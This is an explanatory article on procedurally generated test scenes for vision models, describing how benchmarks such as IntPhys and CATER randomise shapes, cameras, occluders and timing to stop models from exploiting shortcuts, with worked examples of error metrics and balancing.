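# Procedurally generated test scenes for vision models: randomising shapes, textures, cameras and occluders to prevent shortcuts

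## What is a procedurally generated vision test, and what is a shortcut?

A procedurally generated vision test is a set of images or videos made by a computer program to test what a machine vision system can do. The program randomly chooses which objects appear, what they look like, how they move, where the camera is and what hides what. It then renders the scene, much as a video game does, and records the correct answer. Researchers use such tests to measure abilities like counting objects, tracking an object that has gone behind a screen, or predicting whether two objects will collide.

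Randomising the scenes is meant to keep a model from reaching right answers in ways the designers didn't intend, for instance by attending to the one corner of the screen where the decisive event always happens. In *IntPhys 2019*, a benchmark on everyday physics, Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2018) vary the objects, paths and cameras to make the task hard to solve from certain frames or parts of the screen alone.

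### How the program makes a scene

*Physion* (Bear, Wang and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark built to compare people and models, illustrates the steps well. Each of its films contains a red object and a yellow object. The viewer sees the opening and must predict whether the two will touch before everything comes to rest.

The designers first list the scene parameters, which are all the quantities the program can set. For a row of dominoes, these include the positions and orientations of the blocks and the push that starts them falling, as well as the blocks' colours and textures, the camera's position, the background, and any objects that take no part in the action. The designers then choose a probability distribution over these parameters, which sets how often each value and each combination of values occurs. The program draws a value for every parameter and passes them to a simulator, which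 computes how the objects move over time. Physion uses ThreeDWorld, a simulator based on the game engine Unity, and runs it until all the objects have stopped. A renderer then turns the simulated states into images from the virtual camera's viewpoint, producing a video of five to ten seconds at 30 frames a second.

The program adds the label last. The simulator records every contact between objects, so the program can look up whether red touched yellow, and nobody has to watch the film. For the test that people took, Bear and colleagues kept generating scenes until each of eight scenarios had 150 films, half of them ending in contact.

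Impossible events need one more step, because a simulator runs on fixed physical rules and won't make a ball vanish on its own. The designers have to intervene, for example by joining the beginning of one film to the end of another, and they then label each film by whether they intervened.

Some scene parameters determine the answer. In the domino scene, the spacing of the blocks determines whether the last one falls. Parameters that should not affect the answer, such as the colour of the floor, are called nuisance factors. Whether a parameter is a nuisance factor depends on the question. An object's shape matters if the question is whether it will roll, but not if the question is whether it still exists behind a screen. A nuisance factor can still change the image a lot. For example, moving the camera changes nearly every pixel of a film of a collision without affecting the collision itself.

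### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. Its best-known example is a classifier that recognises cows on grass but fails on a cow on a beach, because it relied on the grass. A shortcut can also be defined as the cue itself, meaning anything that predicts the right answer in a test without requiring the ability the test is supposed to measure.

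They also built a toy example in which a simple neural network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When location no longer matches shape, its performance drops to chance, because it had learned to use location and ignore shape.

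If all four corners come up equally often in this arrangement, knowing only that an object is on the left doesn't help predict whether it is a star, and neither does knowing only that it is at the top. Together, the two facts determine whether it is a star. A designer who checked the variables one at a time would miss the shortcut, because each variable is evenly spread.

The idea can be made formal. Write c for the parameters that fix the answer and n for the nuisance factors. The program computes the label y from c alone, and renders the image or video x from c and n together. Let P be the distribution from which the test draws c and n. A feature s(x), meaning anything a model could compute from the pixels, is a shortcut if two conditions hold:

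- Under P, s(x) carries information about y. In symbols, I(s(x); y) > 0, where I is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing s(x) reduces the uncertainty about y.
- There is another way of drawing n, with c and the labelling rule left alone and the question still answerable from the picture, under which I(s(x); y) = 0.

In the toy case, c is the shape, n is the location, and s(x) is the diagonal on which the object lies. If stars and moons are equally common, s(x) carries one bit of information about the label under the original arrangement, which is enough to determine it. If the program draws the location independently of the shape, s(x) carries no information about the label. The question must stay answerable because a camera pointing at a blank wall would make every feature useless, including the intended one.

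This definition covers only the shortcuts that a different draw could remove. If a rendering fault appeared whenever the program deleted an object, a model could pass by detecting the fault. That would be a shortcut in the ordinary sense, but varying the textures and camera angles would not break the fault's link with the answer. The definition also depends on someone deciding what counts as a nuisance. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this when they write that the intended solution is in the eye of the beholder.

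Real footage is full of such cues. In *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?*, Choi, Gao and colleagues (2019) picture a swimmer with the body masked out and point out that a model can still answer "swimming" because the pool is in view. This much-repeated example is an illustration, and the paper reports no accuracy on masked videos, but later papers tend to cite it as an experimental result. Zhou, Kadav and colleagues (2021), for example, write in *Hopper* that researchers found models answering this way.

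They took a network trained to recognise places, such as a kitchen or a stadium, and fitted a simple classifier on its output to name the action in UCF-101, a collection of 13,320 clips showing 101 kinds of action. The classifier got 59.7% right, compared with 1.0% for guessing. Their measure of the dataset's scene bias is the natural logarithm of the ratio between these two accuracies, which is 4.09. The figure is 1.26 for Diving48, a set of diving clips whose settings all look alike.

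The footage contains that cue, but a model could in principle ignore it. To test this, Choi and colleagues trained an action recogniser in the normal way and tried to identify the type of scene from its internal features. They were right 29.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% by guessing. The figure fell to 2.9% when they added training penalties for encoding the scene and for naming actions with the people masked out. The new model also did better on other datasets, and the relative gain was largest where the scene was least useful: from 18.0% to 20.5% on Diving48, compared with 83.5% to 84.5% on UCF-101.

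An earlier study, *Human Action Recognition without Human* (He, Shirakabe and colleagues, 2016), provides a direct counterpart to the swimmer. The researchers blacked out the central area of UCF-101 clips and ran an already trained recogniser on what was left. It scored 47.42%, compared with 84.30% on the full picture. The 47.42% is best read as a rough figure, because the mask was a fixed region that did not follow the person's outline and may have left parts of people visible.

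The background is still useful evidence of an action, as a pool is of swimming. *Improving action classification with brain-inspired deep networks* (2025) reports that people chose the right action out of five 76% of the time when they saw only the background of a video, and 94% of the time when they saw only the body. Guessing would give 20%. But if the swimmers in a test are always in pools, a model that recognises only pools can score as well as one that recognises swimming.

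Breaking the link requires deliberately redrawing the nuisance factor, which can be done even with real film. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky, 2025) used clips in which a person performing one action appears against the background of another, and offered five possible answers. An older video classifier named the background's action in 55.41% of clips and the person's in 35.81%. InternVL3, a family of video-language models, did better, but even its 78-billion-parameter version chose the background's action slightly more often than the person's, 48.39% to 45.73%. Larger models in the family named the person's action more often without making fewer background errors. Giving the model more frames increased correct answers and reduced background errors, which suggests that some of the reliance on background comes from seeing too little of the movement.

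### The violation-of-expectation test

Many generated video tests borrow their method from research on infants, who cannot say what they think. The psychologist Jean Piaget observed that babies younger than about eight or nine months do not search for a toy they have just watched someone hide. He concluded that, for them, the toy had stopped existing. Others objected that babies this young might be unable to search for it.

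Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, found a way round this by measuring how long babies looked. They showed 21 infants a screen swinging back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until the infants lost interest, and then put a box behind it. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, and stopped against it at 120 degrees. In the impossible event, the screen swung through the full 180 degrees, as though the box were gone, then swung back to reveal the box intact. A baby with no idea that the box still existed should have looked longer at the possible event, because the shorter swing was new, but the infants looked longer at the impossible one.

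A violation-of-expectation test checks whether a viewer responds differently to a physically impossible event than to a matched possible one. The hard part is matching the two events. Babies might just like big movements, so the experimenters tested a second group of 22 with the box beside the screen, where it blocked nothing, and found no overall preference for the screen's full swing.

The lighting could also have given away the impossible event. To produce that event, the experimenters switched the lighting between two identical alleys on either side of a one-way mirror, which caused a brief flicker that was absent from the possible event. They used the same switch in the opening phase to get the babies used to it. The full swing in the second group also involved the switch, so the flicker is unlikely to explain the result.

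Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, habituated 36 infants to different versions of the drawbridge display and concluded that preferences for the new and the familiar determined how long they looked. In machine vision terms, they argued that the test had a shortcut. Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024), in *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*, defend the method and point out that the effect disappears when the box is out of the way or absent. But they accept that longer looking proves little until researchers have examined the simpler explanations. Test results from vision models call for the same caution.

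Because a model has no gaze to time, Riochet and colleagues ask it for a plausibility score, a single number for how possible the events in a video are. If the model works by prediction, the score can be calculated from its errors. A model that has learned from possible events should predict new possible events fairly well but make large errors when a ball fails to reappear.

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, spell out the calculation for V-JEPA, a video model from Meta. The model takes a short run of frames beginning at time t and converts it into a list of numbers, its internal representation. From this it predicts the representation of the frames that come next. The researchers then encode the frames that really do come next, and measure the distance between the two:

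S(t) = ‖ predicted representation − actual representation ‖₁

The double bars with the small 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences, entry by entry. Sliding the window along the video gives a series of these errors, and either their average or their maximum serves as the surprise score for the whole video, with higher surprise meaning lower plausibility. Garrido and colleagues found that the maximum works better for judging videos singly, plausibly because a violation lasts only a few frames and an average dilutes it. Language models that answer in text don't produce such an error, so the researchers showed them both videos and asked which was impossible.

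Surprise has many causes besides broken physics. As Riochet and colleagues note, a model may predict an object's position well but fail to reproduce its texture, and some ordinary events, like the roll of a die, are unpredictable for everybody. A possible film with a intricately patterned carpet could therefore produce more surprise in a model than an impossible film with a plain one. The usual remedy is a matched set of videos built from the same material, so that the carpet stays the same and only the physics differs. Even then, the method can show that a model registers a violation, but not that it could use the same information to plan an action or describe the scene.

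### From CLEVR to Kubric

The modern line of generated visual tests begins with CLEVR (2017), a set of questions about still images of simple solids, such as how many cubes are to the left of a sphere. IntPhys (2018) used videos of possible and impossible events, made in the commercial game engine Unreal Engine. CATER (2019) put CLEVR-like objects in motion and tested whether models could tell where a particular object ended up after others had covered it or carried it away. Hopper later introduced a version of CATER with less bias in its timing. Physion (2021) added rolling, toppling and draped cloth. Kubric, an open-source tool released in 2022, combines a physics simulator with the rendering program Blender, so researchers can build new tests without assembling the pipeline themselves.

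One advantage of generated scenes over collected footage is that their labels are exact, even for hidden objects. A person annotating a film can only guess where a ball is while a screen hides it, but the simulator computes its position in every frame. Physion supplies this position along with the depth, speed and outline of each object.

Filmed scenes are even harder to control. InfLevel, a benchmark of filmed physical events, carefully matches its possible and impossible videos in pairs, but Garrido and colleagues still found lighting differences within the pairs. The rendered pairs in IntPhys, by contrast, match down to the pixel.

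Generated scenes are also easy to make in large numbers and to reproduce. In *TACIT Benchmark*, Medeiros (2026) made 6,000 visual puzzles from a single seed, the number that starts a random generator, and anyone with the code and the same seed can make them again. But generating more scenes does not remove shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues observe that shortcuts persist even in very large datasets. If a generator places moons in only two corners, it will do so in every picture, however many it makes.

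## What does IntPhys randomise, and what does each variation block?

IntPhys is a collection of short rendered videos of simple objects standing still or moving. Half of the test videos show something physically impossible. Riochet and colleagues divide the collection into three blocks, each about one principle of everyday physics. In the impossible videos, an object vanishes or appears out of nowhere (object permanence), changes shape (shape constancy), or jumps from one place to another without crossing the space between (continuous paths).

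The blocks test different abilities. A model can notice a missing object only if it keeps track of objects that are out of sight. Changes of shape are harder to judge, because even a rigid object looks different when the light, distance or viewing angle changes. To notice a jump, a model must also predict where a moving object should be.

### Eighteen scenarios

Every block has the same 18 scenarios, which combine two levels of visibility, three types of motion, and one, two or three objects. The violation happens in plain view in visible scenarios and behind a screen in occluded ones. Objects stay still in static scenes and move in dynamic 1 and dynamic 2 scenes. Impossible videos contain one violation in dynamic 1 and two in dynamic 2.

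This grid is fixed so that it can show where a model starts to fail, much as people start to fail when they have to follow more than about four objects at once. Within each scenario, the program randomises the objects' shapes, textures, distances and paths, the movement of the occluding screen and the position of the camera. Riochet and colleagues write that this is to keep models from "focusing on only certain frames or parts of the screen".

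The program renders 200 videos of each scenario, in 50 sets of four, which gives 3,600 videos per block and 10,800 in all. *Occlusion resistant learning of intuitive physics from videos* (Riochet, Sivic and colleagues, 2020) gives the total as 12,960. The total of 10,800 fits the study of human viewers described below, in which 540 people rated 40 videos each and each video was seen by two people.

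Models can train on 15,000 further videos, which contain all the objects and textures of the test but only possible events, so a model cannot learn from examples what an impossible event looks like. A small development set of 360 videos per block helps researchers choose how to calculate a plausibility score. Bootphon's public code, *intphys-2.0*, lets anyone generate more training scenes, but its developers keep the code for the test scenes private. They describe the training scenes as having "high variability" and the test scenes as having "constrained variability".

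### A set of four videos

The random variation comes on top of careful matching. Consider a static, occluded scene from the permanence block. It begins with either one object or two. A screen rises until it hides everything, stays up for a while and drops again, and then either one object or two come into view. Combining both beginnings with both endings gives four videos:

- 1→1, possible
- 2→2, possible
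- 1→2, impossible
- 2→1, impossible

Every frame that shows the objects occurs in one possible and one impossible video. For example, 2→2 and 2→1 begin with the same two-object frames. The frames in which the screen hides everything are the same in all four videos. A model that receives only one frame therefore can't do better than chance.

Scoring every frame and adding up the scores doesn't help either. Let A₁ and A₂ be the total scores for the frames of the one-object and two-object beginnings, and B₁ and B₂ the totals for the two endings. The possible videos add up to

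(A₁ + B₁) + (A₂ + B₂)

and the impossible videos add up to

(A₁ + B₂) + (A₂ + B₁).

These are the same four numbers, so the two pairs tie, whatever the model looks for in each frame.

The tie holds only if the shared frames are identical. Garrido and colleagues point out that IntPhys stores each frame as a separate image, which avoids compression artefacts. Ordinary video compression records many frames as changes from their neighbours, so the same ending could come out slightly different after a different beginning, and that difference might show where the two parts were joined. Small differences can change a model's answer. Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) found this in *IntPhys 2*, a successor that keeps the sets of four, when they rendered the same scenes three times with barely noticeable differences, such as clouds that had moved a little.

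An experiment with untrained networks suggests that the matching works. Garrido and colleagues measured which video in a pair gave the larger prediction error in 20 versions of V-JEPA with random weights. It was the impossible video 51.4% of the time for permanence, 51.7% for shape and 51.2% for paths, where chance is 50%. A pair lacks the full symmetry of a set of four, but a bias towards fewer objects still doesn't help a model across the whole test, because it leads the model to choose 1→1 over 1→2, which is right, and 2→1 over 2→2, which is wrong.

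### Comparing the start with the end

A model can classify all four videos in the set above correctly using only the first and last frames. If the two frames show the same number of objects, the video is possible, and otherwise it is impossible.

Whether the rule counts as a shortcut is debatable. A model that uses it must retain the first frame and treat a change in the number of objects as wrong, which is part of what object permanence means. But the model doesn't have to track any object, and it would miss a ball that ceased to exist halfway through and then came back.

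The dynamic 2 scenarios contain that kind of event. Each impossible video has two violations, and the second undoes the first. With one and two objects, the counts are 1→1→1 and 2→2→2 in the possible videos, and 1→2→1 and 2→1→2 in the impossible ones. The first and last frames of each video now show the same number of objects, so comparing them can't separate possible videos from impossible ones. Adding up frame scores still produces a tie, because each count appears once at the beginning, once in the middle and once at the end of both pairs.

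A model could still compare the first frame with one from the middle. If the extra object always appeared at the centre of the screen between the second and third seconds, the model would only need to compare that patch at two fixed times. Random variation is needed to block this shortcut. The screen rises at different moments and stays up for different durations, and the objects take different paths, so the time of the violation varies. The paths, distances and camera position also change where the violation appears in the picture. A comparison tied to certain frames and pixels will therefore sometimes cover only empty floor.

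IntPhys needs the matching, the double violation, and the random timing and placement together. With matching alone, a model could detect the violation by comparing the first and last frames. With random timing but no matching, it could use any single-frame cue that happened to correlate with impossible events. A double violation at a fixed time would only change which two frames the model has to compare.

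How well the random timing works depends on how widely the times are spread. Riochet and colleagues say violations occur at unpredictable moments but don't give the distribution of times. Since the code for the test scenes is private, outsiders can only estimate it from the development videos.

### What each random variation adds

Matching already keeps appearance from revealing the answer within a set. Random variation between sets makes rules unreliable if they depend on a particular object, place or time. The following table lists the rule each variation blocks and a similar rule it doesn't block, both inferred from the design.

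| What varies | A rule that fails | A rule that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes and textures | Looking for one familiar object or colour | Comparing any object's appearance before and after |
| Distance from the camera | Taking a certain area in pixels to mean one object | Comparing areas within the same video |
| Paths | Checking the spot where objects usually reappear | Reacting to a sudden change anywhere in the picture |
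| Movement of the screen | Comparing two frames at fixed times | Waiting for the screen to drop, then comparing |
| Camera position | Checking a fixed part of the picture | Finding the screen first and checking beside it |
| A second, opposite violation | Comparing the first and last frames | Comparing the first frame with several later ones |

Some of the surviving rules are close to what the test is meant to measure. Most people would say that a model keeps track of objects if it waits for the screen to drop and then checks whether everything has reappeared. Reacting to any sudden change is much less impressive, but a model that does this can still do well in the visible scenarios. Nothing moves in a static scene, so a model that predicts each frame will look like the previous one is wrong only when the violation occurs.

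Comparing neighbouring frames doesn't reveal the violation when the screen hides the change. In a visible scenario, the frames just before and just after the violation occur side by side only in an impossible video. In an occluded scenario, the program switches endings while the screen hides everything, so any two neighbouring frames occur in both a possible and an impossible video. To detect the violation, a model has to compare frames from before the occlusion with frames from after it. If the screen hides the objects for one second, at 15 frames a second, the model has to carry information across about 15 frames.

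IntPhys also supplies a depth map and the outline of every object with each test video, which models may use. If each outline kept the same number throughout a video, a model could pass the permanence block by checking whether object 2 was still on the list. To block this shortcut, the program shuffles the numbers in every frame, so a model has to match the outlines to the objects without them. If something partly covers an object and leaves two pieces visible, each piece gets its own outline.

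### Relative and absolute error

Riochet and colleagues measure errors in two ways, both based on a plausibility score P for each video. The relative error, L_R, compares videos only within a matched set. For each set i, let

e(i) = 1 if P(possible 1) + P(possible 2) < P(impossible 1) + P(impossible 2), and 0 otherwise.

If there are N sets, then

L_R = (1/N) × Σ e(i),

which is the share of sets in which the impossible pair gets the higher total. A model that guesses will have an error of about 0.5.

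Comparing total scores can hide mistakes about single videos. Suppose a model gives the possible videos scores of 0.9 and 0.3 and the impossible ones 0.5 and 0.6. The totals are 1.2 and 1.1, so the set counts as correct, even though one of the possible videos has the lowest score of the four.

The formula also mishandles ties. It uses a strict "less than" sign, so a tie counts as correct, and a model that gave every video the same score would have a relative error of zero. Matching forces a tie when a model scores a video by adding up scores for its single frames, so matching protects against such models only if the evaluation counts a tie as half an error. In practice, rounding will usually break ties between network scores at random, which has much the same effect.

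The absolute error, L_A, compares all the videos with one another:

L_A = 1 − AUC.

AUC stands for the area under a curve. Videos that score above a threshold are classed as possible, and the curve plots the share of possible videos classed this way against the share of impossible ones as the threshold falls. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen possible video scores higher than a randomly chosen impossible one, with ties counting as half. An L_A of 0 means that every possible video scores above every impossible one, and guessing gives 0.5.

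The absolute error is the harder test, because a model has to make its scores comparable across scenes, without the help of matching.

### A counting rule that passes

Matched sets protect against adding up frame scores, but not against every way of combining them. The arithmetic that follows is a worked illustration, not a result that Riochet and colleagues report. Suppose a program counts the objects in each frame of a visible video and uses the smallest count as its plausibility score:

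| Video | Smallest count |
|---|---|
| 1→1, possible | 1 |
| 2→2, possible | 2 |
| 1→2, impossible | 1 |
| 2→1, impossible | 1 |

The possible pair gets 3 and the impossible pair gets 2. The set therefore counts as correct, even though the program contains no model of physics and would give the same scores if someone shuffled the frames.

Riochet and colleagues write that only the order of the frames separates the possible videos from the impossible ones. This holds for the four videos taken together, because the possible pair and the impossible pair contain the same frames, but not for a single video: 2→2 contains only two-object frames, while 2→1 contains a mixture. Summing over frames removes this difference when the pairs are added together, but taking the minimum preserves it.

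The smallest count fails when the screen hides everything, because it is then zero in all four videos. The program can instead use the largest count and treat a larger number as less plausible. The largest counts are 1 and 2 for the possible videos and 2 and 2 for the impossible ones, so the possible pair has the lower total, 3 against 4, and is again rated more plausible. This rule also passes the dynamic 2 sets, where comparing the first and last frames fails. It requires the program to count perfectly and all the objects to be in view together at some point.

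The rule does less well when scored by absolute error, but still clearly better than guessing. Its absolute error would be 0.25 within a single scenario. The error would be 0.36 if scenes with one, two and three objects were ranked together and the alternative version of each scene had one object fewer.

This program is only an illustration, but many real models also summarise a video by its most extreme frame. If a model predicts crowded scenes less accurately and uses its largest prediction error as the surprise score, the impossible pair will tend to get higher scores for the same reason. Garrido and colleagues use the largest error when they judge videos one at a time, but not in their main comparison of pairs. One could check for this effect by testing whether a model's errors on ordinary scenes rise with the number of objects.

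### The first networks

Riochet and colleagues tested two kinds of neural network on the benchmark, both of which take in two frames and predict a later one. The first, an encoder-decoder, compresses the two frames into a short description and expands this into a prediction. The second is a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces predictions and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real outcomes. The discriminator's output also serves as the plausibility score.

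Both networks predict masks, which mark each pixel as background, screen or object. In early trials, networks that predicted pixels failed to produce convincing motion, especially for small objects against a rich background. Masks discard the textures that the generator varies, so those textures mainly challenge the separate network that turns pictures into masks.

The short-term version of each network predicts five frames ahead, or a third of a second. A video's score is the lowest plausibility found at any point in it, because a single impossible moment makes the whole video impossible.

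In the permanence block, the short-term encoder-decoder and the adversarial network both detected many visible violations, but did no better than guessing when a screen hid the violation. The encoder-decoder's relative error was 0.09 for visible violations and 0.49 for hidden ones, and its absolute error was 0.33 and 0.50. The adversarial network's relative error was 0.15 and 0.48.

The 0.09 error is an average over very different scenes. The encoder-decoder made no errors in static scenes, where any change is a violation. With moving objects, its error was 0.17 for one violation and 0.11 for two. It made no errors with a single moving object, but its error rose to 0.27 with three moving objects and one violation. The gap between static and moving scenes is wider in the block on continuous paths, where the visible error was 0.00 in static scenes, but 0.39 with one violation and 0.45 with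 two when objects moved. The network's success with jumps came mostly from noticing changes in scenes where nothing should move.

The researchers attribute the failure behind the screen to memory, since the network predicts only five frames ahead and the screen usually hides the objects for longer. They also trained long-term versions that predict 35 frames ahead, or more than two seconds. Their tables show no improvement on occluded events, although they report one in the text. In the permanence block, the encoder-decoder's occluded error was 0.52 for the long-term version and 0.49 for the short-term one, and the results in the other two blocks were just as close to chance.

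How the networks score a video may be part of the problem. The screen moves at random, so a network will sometimes predict its position badly. If that error is the largest in the video, it will determine the score in all four videos of the set. Garrido and colleagues had a similar problem with objects that enter the scene, which V-JEPA could not predict. They reduced these false alarms by repeating each prediction with different amounts of preceding video and keeping the smallest error.

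The same results make it unlikely that these networks passed because of the counting effect described above. If the networks had simply rated crowded scenes as less plausible, the effect should have helped them in occluded scenes too, because the largest number of objects in view also separates those sets. But random errors about the screen could have masked the effect, and Riochet and colleagues report no control that would settle this.

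The model in the 2020 paper by Riochet and colleagues, which has a built-in way of tracking hidden objects, did much better. It finds the objects in each frame and estimates their positions and speeds. When an object disappears from view, the model keeps moving it along its predicted path and tries to match it with whatever appears later. It then draws the object outlines it expects and compares them with the ones in the video. The plausibility score falls as the mismatch grows.

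This model had an error of 0.19 on occluded permanence events, compared with 0.52 for the older network with long-term prediction. On visible events, the errors were 0.05 and 0.07. This is good evidence that the occluded scenarios measure something the visible ones do not. However, the model's designers built in the idea that objects persist and trained parts of the model on the objects' true positions and outlines. V-JEPA, which has no such built-in idea of objects, later picked the impossible video in 98% of IntPhys pairs.

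### How people did

IntPhys also tested 540 people, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to see how hard the task is for humans. Each participant first watched eight physically possible scenes, and was then told that some of the coming videos showed events that could not happen in the real world, but not what kind of events. Participants rated 40 randomly chosen videos from 1 (most implausible) to 6 (most plausible). This took about seven minutes and paid a dollar.

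People made errors on 18% of visible and 30% of occluded videos in the permanence block, 22% and 30% in the shape block, and 28% and 47% in the path block. The paper's text reports the near-chance result for paths in the visible condition, but its tables show it in the occluded one. An object that jumps while hidden still comes out from behind the screen, but at the wrong time or place, and most viewers didn't notice.

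These percentages come from judgements of single videos, so they are not comparable with the networks' relative errors. The 2020 paper still sets them side by side, which makes its tracking model look better than people at permanence behind the screen, with an error of 0.19 against 0.30. The appendix of the original paper also gives relative errors for people, and on that measure people do better than the model. All the figures in this table are relative errors.

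| | Permanence, visible | Permanence, occluded | Shape, visible | Shape, occluded | Paths, visible | Paths, occluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder, short-term | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Encoder-decoder, long-term | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Tracking model (2020) | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| People | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.42 |

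On this measure, people did about as well as the simple networks on visible permanence events and far better when the screen hid the violation. They also did better than the tracking model in all three occluded conditions. The human scores may be slightly too high, because ratings on a six-point scale tie more often than network scores and the formula counts ties as correct.

Bordes and colleagues argue that the plain walls IntPhys uses to hide objects look artificial and that this lowered human performance. Their own test hid objects with cups, cloth and a moving camera, and people made far fewer errors. But that test also had different scenery and took a majority vote among three raters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the walls.

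The second violation in dynamic 2 videos made them easier for people to judge when the violations were visible. In the permanence block, human error fell from 24% with one violation to 19% with two. When the violations happened behind the screen, a second one didn't help, and the error rates were 29% and 30%. Riochet and colleagues suggest that people had started to check only whether the number of objects was the same at the end as at the beginning, and so missed an object that disappeared in the middle and came back.

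The evidence that viewers relied on the start and end alone is weak. All four videos in a set begin and end consistently, so viewers who did this would have been guessing in these scenes, with an error of 50%. The actual error was 30%, so many viewers must have noticed what happened in between. The relative errors fit the suggestion slightly better, rising from 0.12 with one hidden violation to 0.16 with two, but even they suggest that only some viewers did this, and only some of the time.

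## Which shortcuts do random generators leave in?

A program can sample every scene parameter evenly and still produce a test in which some answers are more common than others. The answer often depends on something the program never samples directly, such as the last moment when an object is visible. That moment depends on which objects move, when they move and which objects cover others, so it can cluster at one point in the video even if each of those is sampled evenly. Similarly, when someone rolls three fair dice, the highest number is a six 42% of the time and a one less than 0.5% of the time.

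IntPhys avoids much of this with its matched sets, but many generated tests rely on random draws alone.

### Reading the answer from the last frame

Girdhar and Ramanan (2019), in *CATER*, set out to build video tasks that a model could not solve one frame at a time. Their hardest task resembles the shell game, in which a ball is hidden under one of several cups and the cups are moved around. A small gold object called the snitch stands on a table among cubes, spheres, cylinders and cones. For 300 frames the objects turn, slide and hop to new places. A cone can land on the snitch and carry it along, and a larger cone can then cover the first. A grid divides the table into 36 squares, and the model has to name the square that holds the snitch at the end.

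The program splits each video into slots of 30 frames. In each slot, it goes through the objects in random order, tries to give each one an action that causes no collision, and picks the action's start and end at random. The rules are the same for every slot, but when Zhou and colleagues sampled one frame per second, 13 per video, they found the snitch in full view in the last sampled frame of 58% of videos. In another 14%, it last appeared in the second-last sampled frame.

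A simple model shows where the pile-up comes from. Suppose that a visible snitch goes out of view with probability h between one sampled frame and the next, and that a hidden one comes back with probability r. The share of videos in which it is visible then settles at v = r/(h + r). Whenever the snitch is visible in the final frame, that frame is also the last sighting, so this happens with probability v. For the last sighting to come k frames earlier, the snitch must have been visible then, disappeared, and stayed hidden until the end:

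P(last sighting k frames before the end) = v × h × (1 − r)^(k−1)

Setting h to 0.24 and r to 0.33 reproduces the 58% and the 14%, and predicts about 9% for the frame before those. CATER's actual rules are more complicated, but last sightings will tend to cluster at the end of any video in which hidden objects can reappear.

A model could exploit this by reading the snitch's square from the last frame and guessing when the snitch is out of sight. If it read perfectly and guessed blindly among the 36 squares, it would score

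0.58 + 0.42 × 1/36 ≈ 0.59.

Zhou and colleagues trained a version of their model on only the last frame of each video, and it scored 61.1%. The best network that Girdhar and Ramanan had tried used 64 frames and scored 60.2%. With about 1,650 test videos, even a difference of two points could be chance.

Girdhar and Ramanan had run a single-frame baseline, a model that receives only one frame at a time. It scored 7.4%, or 15.3% when a second network combined the frames in order, which suggested that the task required the whole video. But the baseline averaged its answers over frames from across the video, so the last frame counted no more than the others. It also had to learn what a snitch looks like from the final answers alone, while the last-frame model of Zhou and colleagues used an object detector already trained on labelled scenes of the same kind. A low single-frame score is reassuring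 only if the baseline uses the right frame and can extract the answer from it.

### Spreading the last sighting evenly

To remove the pile-up, Zhou and colleagues generated a very large number of videos under the same rules and sorted them by the frame in which the snitch was last visible. They then kept a random sample of a little over 500 videos for each of the 13 frames. This is called balancing, which means choosing scenes so that a variable that could reveal the answer is evenly spread. The resulting dataset, CATER-h, has 7,080 videos, and only 104 of its 1,456 test videos show the snitch in the last frame.

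The table gives the percentage of correct squares on both versions. TSM and TPN are general video-recognition networks. Shamsian and colleagues (2020) built a model specifically for following hidden objects and trained it with the snitch's position labelled in every frame. Zhou and colleagues built Hopper.

| Model | Frames used | CATER | CATER-h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-frame model | 1 | 61.1 | 41.8 |
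| TSM | 13 | 64.0 | 44.0 |
| TPN | 32 | 65.3 | 50.2 |
| Shamsian and colleagues | 300 | 74.8 | 51.4 |
| Hopper | 13 | 73.2 | 68.4 |

The model by Shamsian and colleagues scored slightly higher than Hopper on the original videos but 17 points lower on the balanced ones.

Shortcuts probably don't explain all of each fall. When the snitch is last seen early in the video, it spends longer out of view, so even a model that really follows objects has more chances to lose it. A plain tracking method that Zhou and colleagues built fell from 46.0% to 37.2%.

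Hopper's small fall should be interpreted with similar caution, because its designers built in part of the solution. Hopper works in steps, each picking out an object in some frame. During training, they steered the first step to the last sighting of the snitch and the second to whatever then covered it. They didn't guide later steps in this way. In 778 of the 1,025 test videos on which Hopper took five or more steps, the third step jumped to the latest frame its settings allowed.

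That jump often works because, in CATER, lifting a cone off the snitch usually reveals it. The cone that covers the snitch after its last sighting therefore normally still covers it at the end. A model can find the last sighting, note which cone came down, and look for that cone in the final frame. The model has to remember the cone, but it doesn't have to track it in between unless a larger cone has hidden it.

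### Guessing among the cones

On CATER-h, a model that sees only the last frame and reads it perfectly should score about 10%. The snitch is visible in that frame in 7.1% of the test videos, and guessing blindly on the others adds 2.6 points. The actual last-frame model scored four times as much.

Zhou and colleagues looked for the cause and found what they call a cone bias. Only cones can contain the snitch, so if it is out of sight at the end, it is probably under one of them. In test videos that end with a cone covering the snitch, a random guess among the cones that no other cone covered was right 48.26% of the time, which suggests that there were typically only about two cones to choose from.

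This is more than enough to explain the result. If every missing snitch were under a cone, a model that used only the last frame and guessed this way would score about 52%. The real maximum is somewhat lower, because some missing snitches are behind another object instead. Zhou and colleagues also mention that the snitch ends up in some squares more often than others, and suspect further biases in the objects' sizes and shapes.

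They regard the cone bias as closer to a feature of the dataset than a flaw. A model that uses it has correctly learned that a missing object must be inside something that can hold it. But the model does not track the snitch through the video, which was the point of the task.

### A coin that never moved

In CATER, the time when the target was last visible varied, but it was usually near the end of the video. Some generators keep a decisive variable completely fixed while randomising everything else.

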